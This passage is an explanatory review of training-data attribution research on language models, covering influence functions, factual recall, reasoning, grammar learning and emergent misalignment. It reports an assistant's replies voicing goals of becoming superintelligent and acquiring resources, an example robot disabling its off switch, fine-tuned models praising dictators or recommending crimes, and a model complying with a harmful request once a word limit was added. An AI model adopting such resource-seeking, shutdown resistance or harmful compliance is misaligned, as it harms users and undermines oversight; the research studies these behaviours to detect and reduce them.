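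Many of the queries were replies from an AI assistant, a larger model that had also been fine-tuned. The scores can help explain why a pretrained model gives such a reply some probability, but not why the assistant produced it. The scores also leave out the attention heads. Grosse and colleagues checked the scores on the 810-million-parameter model against the proximal Bregman response function, which describes a small adjustment to the trained model. They did not retrain any model on changed data.

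### How widely influence is spread

Here a score of 1 means one more copy of a passage should raise the log-probability of the completion by 1, which multiplies its probability by about 2.7. For the 52-billion-parameter model, scores above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight queries that Grosse and colleagues plotted had a passage above 1. A completion with a one-in-a-million probability has a log-probability of about −14, so it would take around 140 passages with a score of 0.1 to account for it. Grosse and colleagues conclude that the model learned these completions from many passages together.

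The influence was still very uneven. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total helpful influence, depending on the query, and the highest scores roughly followed a power law. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) later found the same pattern in Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Given this pattern, a longer search should keep finding passages with higher scores, so the "most influential" text in such studies is only the most influential in the sample.

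Grosse and colleagues checked that their method could detect copying by testing it on six famous quotations that the assistant could complete. The top-ranked passages always contained the quotation. They found no clear copying in the assistant's ordinary replies, even among the 10,000 passages chosen for shared words, where copies should be easiest to find.

### More abstract text in larger models

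As with the query about being shut down, the smallest model's top passages often shared only words with the query. For a maths problem about a girl selling clips to her friends, the passage shown for the 810-million-parameter model came from a lawsuit about the clips that secure a lift. The 52-billion-parameter model's top passage solved a trigonometry problem, and its next one calculated the average number of friends in a group. For a search algorithm with its variables renamed A, B, C and D, the passage shown for the small model repeated those letters, while the large model's top passages included the same algorithm in another programming language, with ordinary variable names.

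By contrast, for simple facts, such as that economists often measure inflation with the Consumer Price Index, the top passages often contained the answer at every model size.

These examples look more orderly than the raw rankings. Grosse and colleagues usually left out passages whose influence came from just a few tokens, because these passages often seemed irrelevant. The researchers don't know whether such passages are errors or real influences. For the small model on the clips problem, they skipped five passages that only repeated words such as "add". Some of the published examples also ranked second, third or fourth. This selection makes the top passages easier to interpret, but also makes an interpretation seem better supported than it is.

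A comparison between languages is more convincing because nobody has to judge whether a passage is relevant. Grosse and colleagues took the ten most influential English passages for each of two queries, translated the queries into Korean and Turkish, and recomputed the influence scores. In the smallest model, the English passages had almost no influence on the translated queries. Their influence grew with model size, which fits the idea that larger models depend less on shared words. But the test covers only two queries, and the scores could still be wrong.

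Ruis and colleagues also found foreign-language text among the top documents for some factual questions. One top document for a question about the tallest mountain was a Portuguese news story about a climber on Everest. They found such cases only when a keyword happened to match, so they can't say how common they are or whether they depend on model size.

Ruis and colleagues also compared the scores of their 7B and 35B models, which had the same training data. For 36 identical prompts, the average correlation was only 0.02. They connect this with the finding that larger models draw on more abstract text, but the low correlation is weak evidence for that, because scores from small models of the same size were also nearly uncorrelated when only the random seed differed.

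### Facts in the wrong order

In Grosse and colleagues' most surprising result, the influential passages for the prompt "The first President of the United States was" mentioned the presidency before George Washington. To test this word-order pattern, they wrote sentences about invented facts, such as Zorald Pfaff being the first President of the Republic of Astrobia, and computed how much each would influence the matching query.

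Rewording a sentence made little difference to its influence as long as the name came last. Putting the name first greatly reduced the influence. Deleting the words about the presidency didn't change the influence that remained, so it came from the name rather than the fact. Translation showed the same effect. Reversing the order of the languages in one influential English–Mandarin passage reduced its influence score for translating into Mandarin from 0.116 to 0.030. The Mandarin text alone scored 0.020.

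They suggest this happens because a model uses different layers to process words it has already read and words it is about to predict. Reading "Zorald Pfaff was the first President" trains the model to predict the office after the name, but does little to train the upper layers to produce the name after the office.

The experiment measured influence near the finished model's parameters, so the model might still have learned both directions over the course of full training. Berglund and colleagues soon tested this by fine-tuning GPT-3 and Llama models in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). Models trained on statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies" could not answer "Who composed Abyssal Melodies?" The influence scores had therefore reflected a real failure to generalise, at least in fine-tuning.

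### Role-play or planning?

Grosse and colleagues also studied replies in which the assistant sounded dangerous. In one, it said its goal was to become superintelligent and acquire resources, and in another, it planned to make paperclips until resources ran out. For the 52-billion-parameter model, nearly all the training passages ranked most influential were articles about the risks of powerful AI. One describes a robot that disables its own off switch because it can't fetch coffee once it is switched off.

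Grosse and colleagues take this as support for a simple explanation, that the model imitates descriptions of how such an AI behaves. If the replies came from real planning, they would have expected to find passages about complex plans, and they found none. They call this absence weak evidence, because a general planning ability might come from so many texts that none would rank near the top. The scores can't show which explanation is right. Training a model without articles about dangerous AI would test whether such replies depend on them, but Grosse and colleagues did not do this.

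### Text that states a fact and text that makes it likelier

Chang and colleagues found that the sentences that state a fact are often different from the sentences that influence a model's recall of it. They repeated the comparison on the whole pretraining corpus of their 8-billion-parameter model, using 5,415 facts. For each fact, they took the top ten passages from each method and ran the same test, training the model for one extra step.

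| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the fact's probability after one step |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (word matching) | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko (text embeddings) | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar (gradients) | 51.5% | 2.11% |

Another language model judged which passages support each fact. A manual check of 200 passages found that about 12% of its judgments were wrong, too few to explain the gap.

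Many of the influential passages contained partial clues. About 62% of TrackStar's top passages contained at least part of the answer, such as one word of a name, and might simply have made that word more likely. For the prediction that a man called Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a professor with the same first name. The model may associate the name with Ethiopia and therefore predict the country's capital. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage included his birthplace, Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a reasonable inference.

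Such guesses can also produce errors. The model wrongly answered that the word "Présent" is English, and one of the top passages repeatedly stated that a web page was only available in English and other languages. Of 1,592 wrong answers, 28.5% had at least one supporting passage among the top ten. Many of these answers were acceptable alternatives, such as calling Ricky Gervais an actor when the dataset's answer was "comedian". For the other wrong answers, most of the top passages matched only part of the question or answer.

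Chang and colleagues also compared models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, this time searching 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences. TrackStar gave sentences that state the fact a higher rank when the model was larger or had trained longer. The researchers conclude that better models learn facts more from text that states them. But better models may just have cleaner gradients, which would improve TrackStar's ranking even if all the models had learned the same way.

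This trend is consistent with the more abstract influences that Grosse and colleagues found in larger models. In both cases, influence shifts from text that shares words with the query to text that shares its meaning, such as other maths problems for a maths problem, or text that states the fact for a factual query.

The extra training step tests influence more directly than reading the passages does, but it favours TrackStar because TrackStar ranks passages by their gradients at the checkpoint where the step starts. The mT5-small retraining experiment gives some independent support, since removing the examples that EK-FAC ranked highest did more damage than removing every example labelled as stating the facts.

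Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) found a very different ranking of the methods in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*. They trained a GPT-2-style model on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia text, gave it the name of a subject, and let it write a sentence. They used each method to search for the training text behind that sentence, then trained the model for one step on the top-ranked passage. This changed the sentence's probability by an average of 159% for BM25 and 3.9% for TrackStar, compared with 1.6% for a random passage.

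Several differences between the studies could explain this. Berdoz and colleagues used whole sentences as queries, which contain many more words to match than short answers do. They counted rises and falls in probability equally, so a passage could score well by making the sentence less likely. They also left out TrackStar's correction for features that all queries share, although this correction had improved its results in Chang and colleagues' tests.

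Berdoz and colleagues did retrain from scratch, but only for four texts from a second model, which was trained on literature. Their method trains the model briefly towards and away from a text, then finds the training passages whose loss differs most between the two resulting models. Removing the passages it ranked highest raised the loss on the four texts more than removing the ones chosen by BM25, Gecko or TrackStar. This result supports their method for literary style, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement about facts.

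### Do models learn methods or look up answers?

Ruis and colleagues asked the same question about reasoning. They scored 5 million pretraining documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, for Cohere's 7B and 35B models. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 maths questions. For the maths questions, both models calculated slopes, the 7B model also did two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the 35B model also solved linear equations. The query quantity covered the full answer, including the written steps.

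If a model learned a method, documents that teach the method should help with every question that needs it, regardless of the numbers in the question. To test this, Ruis and colleagues compared the scores of all 5 million documents for every pair of questions. For the 7B model, the scores for two slope questions had an average correlation of 0.32, compared with 0.06 for two factual questions.

Some correlation could come from shared format, so they also noted the highest correlation between questions of each type and questions of other types. The table gives the number of pairs within each type that exceeded that correlation.

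| Type of question | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 120 of 190 pairs | 138 of 190 pairs |
| Two-step arithmetic | 84 of 190 pairs | – |
| Linear equations | – | 34 of 190 pairs |
| Facts | 5 of 780 pairs | 0 of 780 pairs |

Ruis and colleagues attribute the correlations for linear equations mainly to superficial similarities, so the evidence for a shared method comes from the slope and arithmetic questions. To check that evidence, they wrote control questions that resemble these but need no reasoning, such as one that states the slope of a line and then asks for it. For the 7B model, the scores for that control question had an average correlation of only 0.05 with the scores for real slope questions.

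The controls don't fully separate method from wording. When the model solves slope problems, it often writes the same formula and the same sentences, changing only the numbers. Two such answers had a correlation of 0.89. Another pair used the same method and had the same result, but one answer had fewer line breaks, and their correlation was 0.55. Some pairs of control questions had correlations of 0.35 or more without any reasoning. A stronger test would compare answers that use the same method in different words.

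### Where the answers rank

Ruis and colleagues then searched the 500 most influential documents for each question, the top 0.01%, for the answer. They found it for 55% of the factual questions with the 7B model and 30% with the 35B model. For the maths questions, they found the answer twice with the 7B model and never with the 35B model, even counting answers whose steps were spread over several documents.

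Part of this contrast comes from the sample. A complete answer to a maths question requires every step, and the 5 million documents in the sample seem to contain few complete answers. When Ruis and colleagues searched a random part of the sample, they found only one more complete answer, with its two steps in documents ranked 896,542nd and 4,997,351st. That case fits their explanation, since a model that looked up the answer should depend on those documents. But the sample may not have contained complete answers to most of the maths questions.

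Searching for single arithmetic steps instead of complete answers allows a fairer comparison with factual questions. The search found 43 documents with a step that the 7B model needed, such as 5 + 4 = 9, and nine of them (21%) ranked in the top 0.02%. Of 73 documents with the answer to a factual question, 35 (48%) ranked that high. For the 35B model, 4 of 7 documents with a needed step and 15 of 17 with a factual answer did so. Documents with factual answers still rank that high more often, but the difference is much smaller than in the search for complete answers. Documents with arithmetic steps also rank far higher than chance, although this could be because they contain arithmetic and not because they contain the right step.

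The best evidence that the models draw on methods comes from the slope questions. Documents showing how to calculate a slope, in code or equations, appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 questions with the 7B model and all 20 with the 35B model. One was a JavaScript function for finding the equation of a line.

Ruis and colleagues also suggest that code is important for reasoning. Documents from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites with many programming questions, were 50 to 62 times more common in the top 50 than in the training data. But code was also over-represented among the most harmful documents, and among the most helpful documents for the control questions. Code may therefore have a large effect on this kind of formatted answer without teaching the model to reason.

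Relative to the amount of information in the answer, individual documents usually had less influence on maths answers than on factual ones. Ruis and colleagues conclude that reasoning draws on a more general set of documents. But in the 35B model, the top documents held a larger share of the total influence for maths than for facts, which seems to conflict with that conclusion. The larger share may be noise, since the top document for the maths question with the most concentrated influence was unrelated to the prompt.

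### Has anyone tested this by retraining?

Ruis and colleagues tested their scores by retraining, but only on fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned a 7B model on 8,000 reading-comprehension examples, removed the 2,000 that scored as most helpful, and trained again with five random seeds. Accuracy was 38%, compared with 57% after removing 2,000 random examples. EK-FAC can therefore find fine-tuning examples that affect accuracy. The test doesn't show that pretraining on documents about slopes taught the models to calculate slopes. Showing that would require pretraining a model without those documents.

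The deletions in *MathaMAGICal* came closer to such a test, though only with a 152-million-parameter model trained briefly. Worked examples and single arithmetic facts clearly mattered, while English descriptions of the procedure did not. These results fit the idea that models learn from demonstrations of a method, although the worked examples also shared the test's format. They also suggest that basic facts matter and that explanations in words may matter less.

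*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) tests a related idea, but it uses "procedural" to mean abstract, structured sequences rather than texts that explain how to do something. Training on such sequences first improved later training on language, code and mathematics. This shows that data without ordinary subject matter can help a model learn, but the paper doesn't test whether the documents that Ruis and colleagues found are responsible for their models' reasoning.

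### Changing the difficulty of the training problems

In *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025) changed the training data based on a pattern in attribution scores. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 17,000 maths and coding problems with long worked solutions by a stronger model, then used EK-FAC to estimate how much each example raised the probability of correct answers.

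Hard maths and coding problems helped most with maths, while easy coding problems helped most with code. Kou and colleagues suggest that models learn logical reasoning from the hard maths and clear structure from the easy code. To test the pattern, they replaced easy maths problems with hard ones and hard coding problems with easy ones, keeping the total number of problems the same. They also made the opposite change, and fine-tuned the 7B model and a 14B model on each dataset. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved. AIME is a difficult school mathematics competition, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

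| Model and training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, original | 10.0 | 6.7 | 77.2 | 33.8 |
| 7B, harder maths and easier code | 20.0 | 16.7 | 78.2 | 35.3 |
| 7B, easier maths and harder code | 13.0 | 10.0 | 76.4 | 30.0 |
| 14B, original | 20.0 | 13.3 | 84.4 | 45.3 |
| 14B, harder maths and easier code | 23.0 | 23.3 | 84.4 | 45.5 |
| 14B, easier maths and harder code | 20.0 | 23.3 | 83.0 | 43.8 |

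The 7B model doubled its AIME 2024 score, but only from three problems to six out of 30. The opposite change also raised both of the 7B model's AIME scores, and it raised the 14B model's AIME 2025 score by the same amount as the recommended change did. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the new problems themselves, whatever their difficulty, or from chance. The comparison has no control that replaces random problems with others of the same difficulty, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

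The results for code fit the prediction better, because the two changes moved the LiveCodeBench score in opposite directions for both models. But the gains from the recommended change were small. With 400 problems, a score near 34% has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, which is larger than the 7B model's gain of 1.5 points.

Many of the solutions in Kou and colleagues' training data include a search for another approach after the right answer, which earlier researchers had criticised as overthinking. Cutting these passages from an example lowered its estimated benefit. To test this prediction, Kou and colleagues had GPT-4o remove all such passages from the training data and fine-tuned the 7B model again. Its score fell from 77.2% to 73.8% on MATH500 and from 33.8% to 32.0% on LiveCodeBench. This supports the prediction, but the edited solutions were also shorter, and they did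 not test removing the same amount of other text.

In the third pattern, the most influential tokens in maths solutions were often connecting words such as "However" and "Therefore", while in code they were headings and syntax. This may reflect what the model learns from each kind of solution, or just which tokens have large gradients. The researchers did not test this pattern by retraining.

Even if the recommended mix of problems is better, a developer might not need influence scores to find it, since others had already recommended hard maths problems without using such scores. Matlin and colleagues argue that researchers should show attribution is valuable by using it to choose better pretraining data than other methods can with the same resources. Kou and colleagues compared their mix with the original data and with the opposite mix, but not with data chosen by a simple rule such as difficulty.

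## How do models learn rules and traits their training data does not plainly show?

When a model gives a fact or a worked solution, a researcher can at least search the training data for text that contains the answer. Searching is much harder when a model learns a grammatical rule from sentences that never use the construction the rule applies to, or gives malicious answers to everyday questions after fine-tuning on insecure code. Attribution could help most in these cases, because researchers don't know in advance what to search for.

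### Learning grammar from indirect evidence

Research on how children learn language distinguishes direct from indirect evidence, as *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) explains. Direct evidence for a rule is a sentence that uses the construction, while indirect evidence is a sentence that lacks it but from which a learner could still infer the rule. For example, in "A lot of actresses that thought about Alice healed themselves", "themselves" has to match "actresses" and not the nearer "Alice". Another sentence with a relative clause in that position would be direct evidence. "The actresses healed themselves" is only indirect evidence, because it has no relative clause between the two words.

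Patil and colleagues showed in *Filtered Corpus Training* (2024) that language models can learn many constructions from a corpus without direct evidence for them. The models must therefore use indirect evidence, but the experiment can't identify which evidence they use. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) also found no consistent effect of direct evidence and left open which indirect evidence is most informative.

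Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, used influence functions to find indirect evidence in training data. They trained five models with 67 million parameters each on 2.4 million sentences from English Wikipedia. The models differed only in their random starting parameters. The study covered 15 grammatical phenomena from BLiMP, a test of pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

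### Turning a preference into a query

An influence score needs the gradient of the query quantity, and accuracy has no useful gradient. A small change in the parameters usually leaves every pair right or wrong as before, so the slope is zero, and at the point where a pair flips, accuracy jumps. Dai and colleagues therefore used the margin m, which is the log-probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one. Their query loss for a pair is

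−log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

A model might assign a log-probability of −40 to "Carlos said that Lori helped him" and −41 to "Carlos said that Lori helped himself". The margin is then 1 and the loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313. If a change to the training data raises the margin to 1.1, the loss falls to 0.287, while accuracy on the pair stays at 100%.

The slope of this loss with respect to the margin is −σ(−m), so pairs that the model already gets right by a wide margin hardly affect the scores:

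| Margin | Model's choice | Loss | Weight in the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | right | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 1 | right | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| −1 | wrong | 1.313 | 0.731 |

For each phenomenon, Dai and colleagues averaged this loss over 307 to 462 pairs and kept the rest for testing. They computed an EK-FAC score for every training sentence and normalised it for the size of the sentence's gradient. They then filtered out the direct evidence with hand-written rules, mostly based on grammatical structure, and treated the 60,000 most helpful remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus, as the indirect evidence for that phenomenon.

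### Retraining without the indirect evidence

EK-FAC scores approximate the proximal Bregman response function, not the effect of retraining, so Dai and colleagues tested them by deleting the 60,000 sentences and retraining. They kept the starting parameters and the order of the remaining data the same. For comparison, they also retrained without 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency, and without the 60,000 that BM25 ranked highest for the words in the query pairs. The table gives accuracy on the held-out pairs for nine of the phenomena, averaged over the five models. The ungrammatical version is in brackets.

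| Example | All data | Without random sentences | Without BM25 sentences | Without indirect evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dress (dresses) crumples | 92.6 | 93.1 | 93.0 | 89.9 |
| There aren't many (all) lights darkening | 96.4 | 96.8 | 96.7 | 92.4 |
| Craig explored that grocery store (stores) | 94.1 | 94.2 | 94.2 | 85.6 |
| Boys that aren't disturbing Natalie suffer (suffers) | 73.6 | 76.5 | 78.2 | 64.2 |
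| Carlos said that Lori helped him (himself) | 77.4 | 77.9 | 77.3 | 61.7 |
| Actresses that thought about Alice healed themselves (herself) | 59.1 | 62.1 | 60.8 | 33.6 |
| Only (Even) Bill would ever complain | 81.9 | 83.9 | 82.4 | 42.0 |
| It's herself who Karen criticized (criticized Karen) | 55.4 | 50.7 | 58.7 | 6.3 |
| Should I ever join? (I should ever join.) | 31.0 | 33.0 | 22.8 | 3.7 |

For all 15 phenomena and all five models, deleting the indirect evidence lowered accuracy more than deleting random sentences. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Deleting the BM25 sentences usually made little difference, so shared words don't explain the result. The effect was also specific to each phenomenon. Deleting a phenomenon's own indirect evidence lowered accuracy by a median of 11.4 points compared with the original model, while deleting another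 phenomenon's evidence lowered it by only 0.3.

For the five phenomena with enough direct evidence, Dai and colleagues also deleted 60,000 randomly chosen sentences of it. This did less damage than deleting the indirect evidence, but it doesn't show that indirect evidence matters more, because they had chosen the indirect sentences for their high influence, and the random sample contained between 13% and 87% of the direct evidence.

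Direct evidence made up at most 34% of the 60,000 most influential sentences for any phenomenon, with a median of 5.7%, partly because the corpus contained so little of it. Direct evidence for the rule behind sentences like "There aren't many lights darkening" made up only 1.2% of the corpus, or about 29,000 sentences, but 15% of the top 60,000 and 90% of the top 100. For this rule, indirect evidence therefore dominates only further down the ranking.

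The filters also let through some sentences that most people would call direct evidence. For three phenomena, including "that grocery store", they catch a construction only when it contains words from BLiMP's lists. "Those products" counts as indirect evidence because "products" is not on the list. In these cases, the experiment tests whether a rule carries over to new words, not whether one construction helps with another. Dai and colleagues did not check a sample of the indirect evidence by hand, so nobody knows how many direct examples got past the other filters.

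### Why poorly learned rules lost the most

The drops were largest for the phenomena on which the original models were least accurate, with a rank correlation of −0.78 between original accuracy and extra drop. Dai and colleagues suggest that the models' performance on these rules depends on a small set of sentences or on fragile surface patterns. Small margins are a simpler reason to expect larger drops. If most margins are close to zero, a small shift reverses many choices, but the same shift would not change the accuracy of a model with margins of 4 or more.

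In five of the 15 phenomena, accuracy fell below 50%, the level expected from guessing. A model that had just lost a rule should end up near 50%. One that is right only 6% of the time consistently prefers the ungrammatical sentence, so the deletion must have changed its preference as well as removed knowledge. This could happen if many training sentences each push the model slightly towards one version and many others towards the other. Deleting the strongest sentences on one side would then reverse the model's preference, even if it never had a general rule.

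BLiMP makes this more likely because it generates the query pairs and the held-out pairs from the same templates. Training sentences that favour a particular template would therefore help with both. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that when the models have not learned the rule well, the deletions may shift only such preferences. Running the same procedure on an arbitrary preference that reflects no rule would show how large this effect is.

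The result for "Only Bill would ever complain" is harder to dismiss as a failure to learn, because the original models scored 82% and their accuracy fell 42 points more than it did after random deletions. Dai and colleagues take this as a sign that models can score well on a benchmark even when their knowledge is fragile.

### What the influential sentences have in common

Dai and colleagues described the indirect evidence by counting how many of a filter's structural conditions each sentence meets. The filter for "Actresses that thought about Alice healed themselves" has two conditions: the verb with the reflexive pronoun must have a subject, and that subject must contain a relative clause. "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" meets only the first, so it scores 0.5. In this sentence, the model must still link "themselves" to "personalities" rather than to the nearby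 noun "ESPN".

The indirect evidence scored higher than matched random sentences in all 11 phenomena where this measure can vary between sentences. Its score was 1.3 to 62 times as high, with a median of 4.7, while its word overlap with the query pairs was only 15% to 33% higher than that of random sentences. This fits the idea that the models carry structure over from one construction to another. But the measure relies on the conditions written into the filter, so it can't detect useful structure that nobody thought of.

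Related phenomena also shared more of their indirect evidence. Two phenomena in the same grammatical category shared an average of 11.7% of their sentences, compared with 5.8% for phenomena in different categories and about 2.5% for random selections. Five of BLiMP's categories contain more than one of the phenomena, and grouping the phenomena by overlap recovered three of those categories. Deleting one phenomenon's evidence did more harm within its category (2.2 points) than outside it (0.4 points).

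Such agreement with linguistic theory is a useful check on attribution, because linguists defined the categories without using influence scores. Dai and colleagues propose grammar as a testbed for attribution methods, and *Under the Influence* (2026) uses four grammatical phenomena, including reflexive pronouns, in a controlled evaluation of influence functions. Even with such small models, Dai and colleagues had to retrain 270 of them and used about 5,700 GPU-hours in total. Their results cover only English, one corpus and one architecture.

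### A trait that spreads beyond its training data

Fine-tuning can also produce a trait that seems unrelated to the training examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the model gave misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the same code was presented as material for a security course.

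One explanation is that the model learned to imitate malicious characters in pretraining, and fine-tuning makes it act like one more often. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* supports this. A few directions in the model's internal activity, present before fine-tuning, carried the broad misalignment. Blocking them throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero.

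The size of the effect is less certain. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced it in *An Emergent Mirage* but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that two models with the same rate of misaligned answers can be misaligned in different ways.

### Replacing the test answer with a direction

To trace such a trait with ordinary influence functions, a researcher would use one malicious answer as the query. But the gradient of that answer reflects everything in it, including its topic, vocabulary and format. A training example can therefore score highly because it shares the answer's topic, even if it has nothing to do with malice.

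*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the answer's loss with a measure of the trait itself and leaves the rest of the influence function unchanged. As a model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers called activations. Researchers can find a direction for a trait by comparing the average activations on answers that show it with those on answers that don't. The query quantity is the dot product v·a, where v is this direction and a is the activations on a test answer. It is larger when the trait is more strongly present.

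The method still needs test answers, because the effect of a parameter change on the activations depends on the text. Kowal and colleagues used the fine-tuned model's most evil answers, as rated by an AI judge. The direction determines which aspect of these answers the method uses.

In one answer, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B model recommended revenge with a black-market weapon, but also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. Kowal and colleagues grouped the training examples by topic, using features from a sparse autoencoder (a separate network that splits activations into more interpretable parts). In this comparison, which covers only one query, the ordinary influence function gave the highest scores to groups about legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence favoured groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

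### From a direction to a simple probe

Concept Influence takes about as much compute as an ordinary influence function. Kowal and colleagues show how simplifying it step by step leads to methods that need no gradients.

1. Drop the Hessian. A training step on example z then changes v·a by an amount proportional to −∇(v·a)·∇L(z).
2. Write both gradients in terms of activations. Let g be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations, and let J be the matrix that describes how the parameters affect them. The score becomes −vᵀ(J_test J_trainᵀ)g.
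3. Replace the matrix in brackets with the identity, which leaves −v·g. This assumes that a step which shifts the activations on the training text shifts those on the test text in the same way.
4. The vector −g points towards activations that make the training answer more likely. Approximate it by the activations on the training answer minus those on the answer that the model would have given itself. The result is the projection difference, a score from Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025).
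5. Leave out the model's own answer. The score is now just v·a for the training answer, which Kowal and colleagues call a vector filter.

The last step discards useful information. Suppose training answer A has a value of 5 along the evil direction, while the model's own answer to the same prompt has a value of 1. For another prompt, training answer B and the model's own answer both have a value of 6. The vector filter ranks B higher, but the projection difference is 4 for A and 0 for B, because B would teach the model nothing new about the trait.

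The third step is also a drastic simplification, since nothing guarantees that two different texts respond alike to a training step. The derivation explains what the probes leave out, but only experiments can show how much it matters. Scoring 1,000 training examples took the following times, excluding the calculation of the Hessian:

| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 s |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 s |
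| Projection difference | 142 s |
| Vector filter | 57 s |

The probes can also score data before any fine-tuning, because they need only the original model.

### Tests on partly misaligned data

Kowal and colleagues tested the four methods on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using four fine-tuning datasets that covered extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty maths solutions. Half the examples in each dataset were misaligned and half normal. They ranked the examples, removed those with the highest or lowest scores, and fine-tuned again. An AI judge then rated the new model's answers for evil and for sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement).

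For the evil trait in Qwen, Concept Influence did better than the ordinary influence function on all four datasets. The probes were competitive on opinions and medical advice, where the training data resembled the test questions. The vector filter sometimes failed completely on the maths data, where the link between the examples and the trait is least obvious. For sycophancy in Qwen, the projection difference did best on opinions and medical advice.

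Fine-tuning on only the 10–20% of examples ranked most influential often made the model more evil than fine-tuning on the whole dataset. For insecure code, Kowal and colleagues report that the evil score rose from about 1% to about 10%. Some of this increase may come from leaving out the normal half of the data, so a random sample of the insecure code would be a fairer comparison than the full mixture.

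These experiments support a narrower conclusion than the grammar study. Dai and colleagues trained every model from scratch, so all its knowledge of English came from a corpus they had scored and could edit. Kowal and colleagues reran only the fine-tuning, on models that had already been extensively pretrained. Their results show which fine-tuning examples bring out a trait, but not which pretraining text made it possible.

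Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, looked for the training images behind a classifier's internal directions for concepts such as snakes. They removed the 10,000 most influential images and retrained the classifier, but a probe detected the concepts just as accurately. A model may therefore form a direction from many examples, even if only a few determine how strongly that direction affects its behaviour.

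### When every example is harmful

When half of a dataset is normal, a method can do well just by separating bad examples from normal ones. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) prevented this by using only harmful examples. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, and ran similar tests with advice about cars and education.

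They also reduced surface similarity by sampling ten answers to each test question from the fine-tuned model, having an AI judge score them, and weighting each answer's gradient by how far its score was from the average for that question. Features shared by all ten answers, such as their topic or language, then tend to cancel out, which leaves mainly the difference between aligned and misaligned answers.

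Each retraining check used 12 combinations of random seed and data order. The table shows the approximate share of misaligned answers after fine-tuning on the career advice.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Random 20% | 45% |
| Most influential 20% | 40% |
| Least influential 20% | 55% |

Filtering with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text, was less effective than filtering by influence scores. Removing the 20% of examples it rated most harmful did not significantly change misalignment, and removing the 20% it rated least harmful raised misalignment only to about 47%. So the influence scores capture something beyond how harmful an example looks.

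The scores were also informative in the middle of the ranking. Paulo and colleagues divided the examples into ten groups by influence and fine-tuned a separate model on each. Misalignment broadly rose with influence, from 20 points below the result for random examples to 20 points above it. Part of this difference reflects how much the models learned from the examples overall, because models trained on the least influential fifth also gave less bad career advice.

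Nobody knows what makes these examples influential. They tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but selecting examples by these qualities had less effect than selecting them by influence. Length, one of the superficial features Rao and colleagues worried about, did not predict influence well either.

Which examples are dangerous also depends on the model. On the car advice dataset, most rank correlations between different models' scores were 0.3 to 0.6, but on the other two datasets some were negative. OLMo's own scores worked better for OLMo than scores from Qwen or Llama models.

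In Paulo and colleagues' runs, scores from different seeds of the same model did agree, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, but in *MathaMAGICal* they were almost uncorrelated. This is probably because Paulo and colleagues' runs all started from the same pretrained model and their scores, unlike MAGIC's, ignored the order of the data.

### Probes on real post-training data

Developers usually face a large, mostly harmless dataset and a few unwanted behaviours. Kowal and colleagues tried their methods on OpenAssistant, a public collection of human-written conversations of which 2–3% are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. The vector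 filter, the simplest of their methods, did best here, although the differences in evil score are small.

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) studies a problem that researchers did not deliberately introduce. After preference training, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers, OLMo 2 7B became more willing to fulfil harmful requests, but only when the request included a formatting instruction. When asked to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, it always refused without a word limit but complied 95% of the time when the prompt added a 50-word limit.

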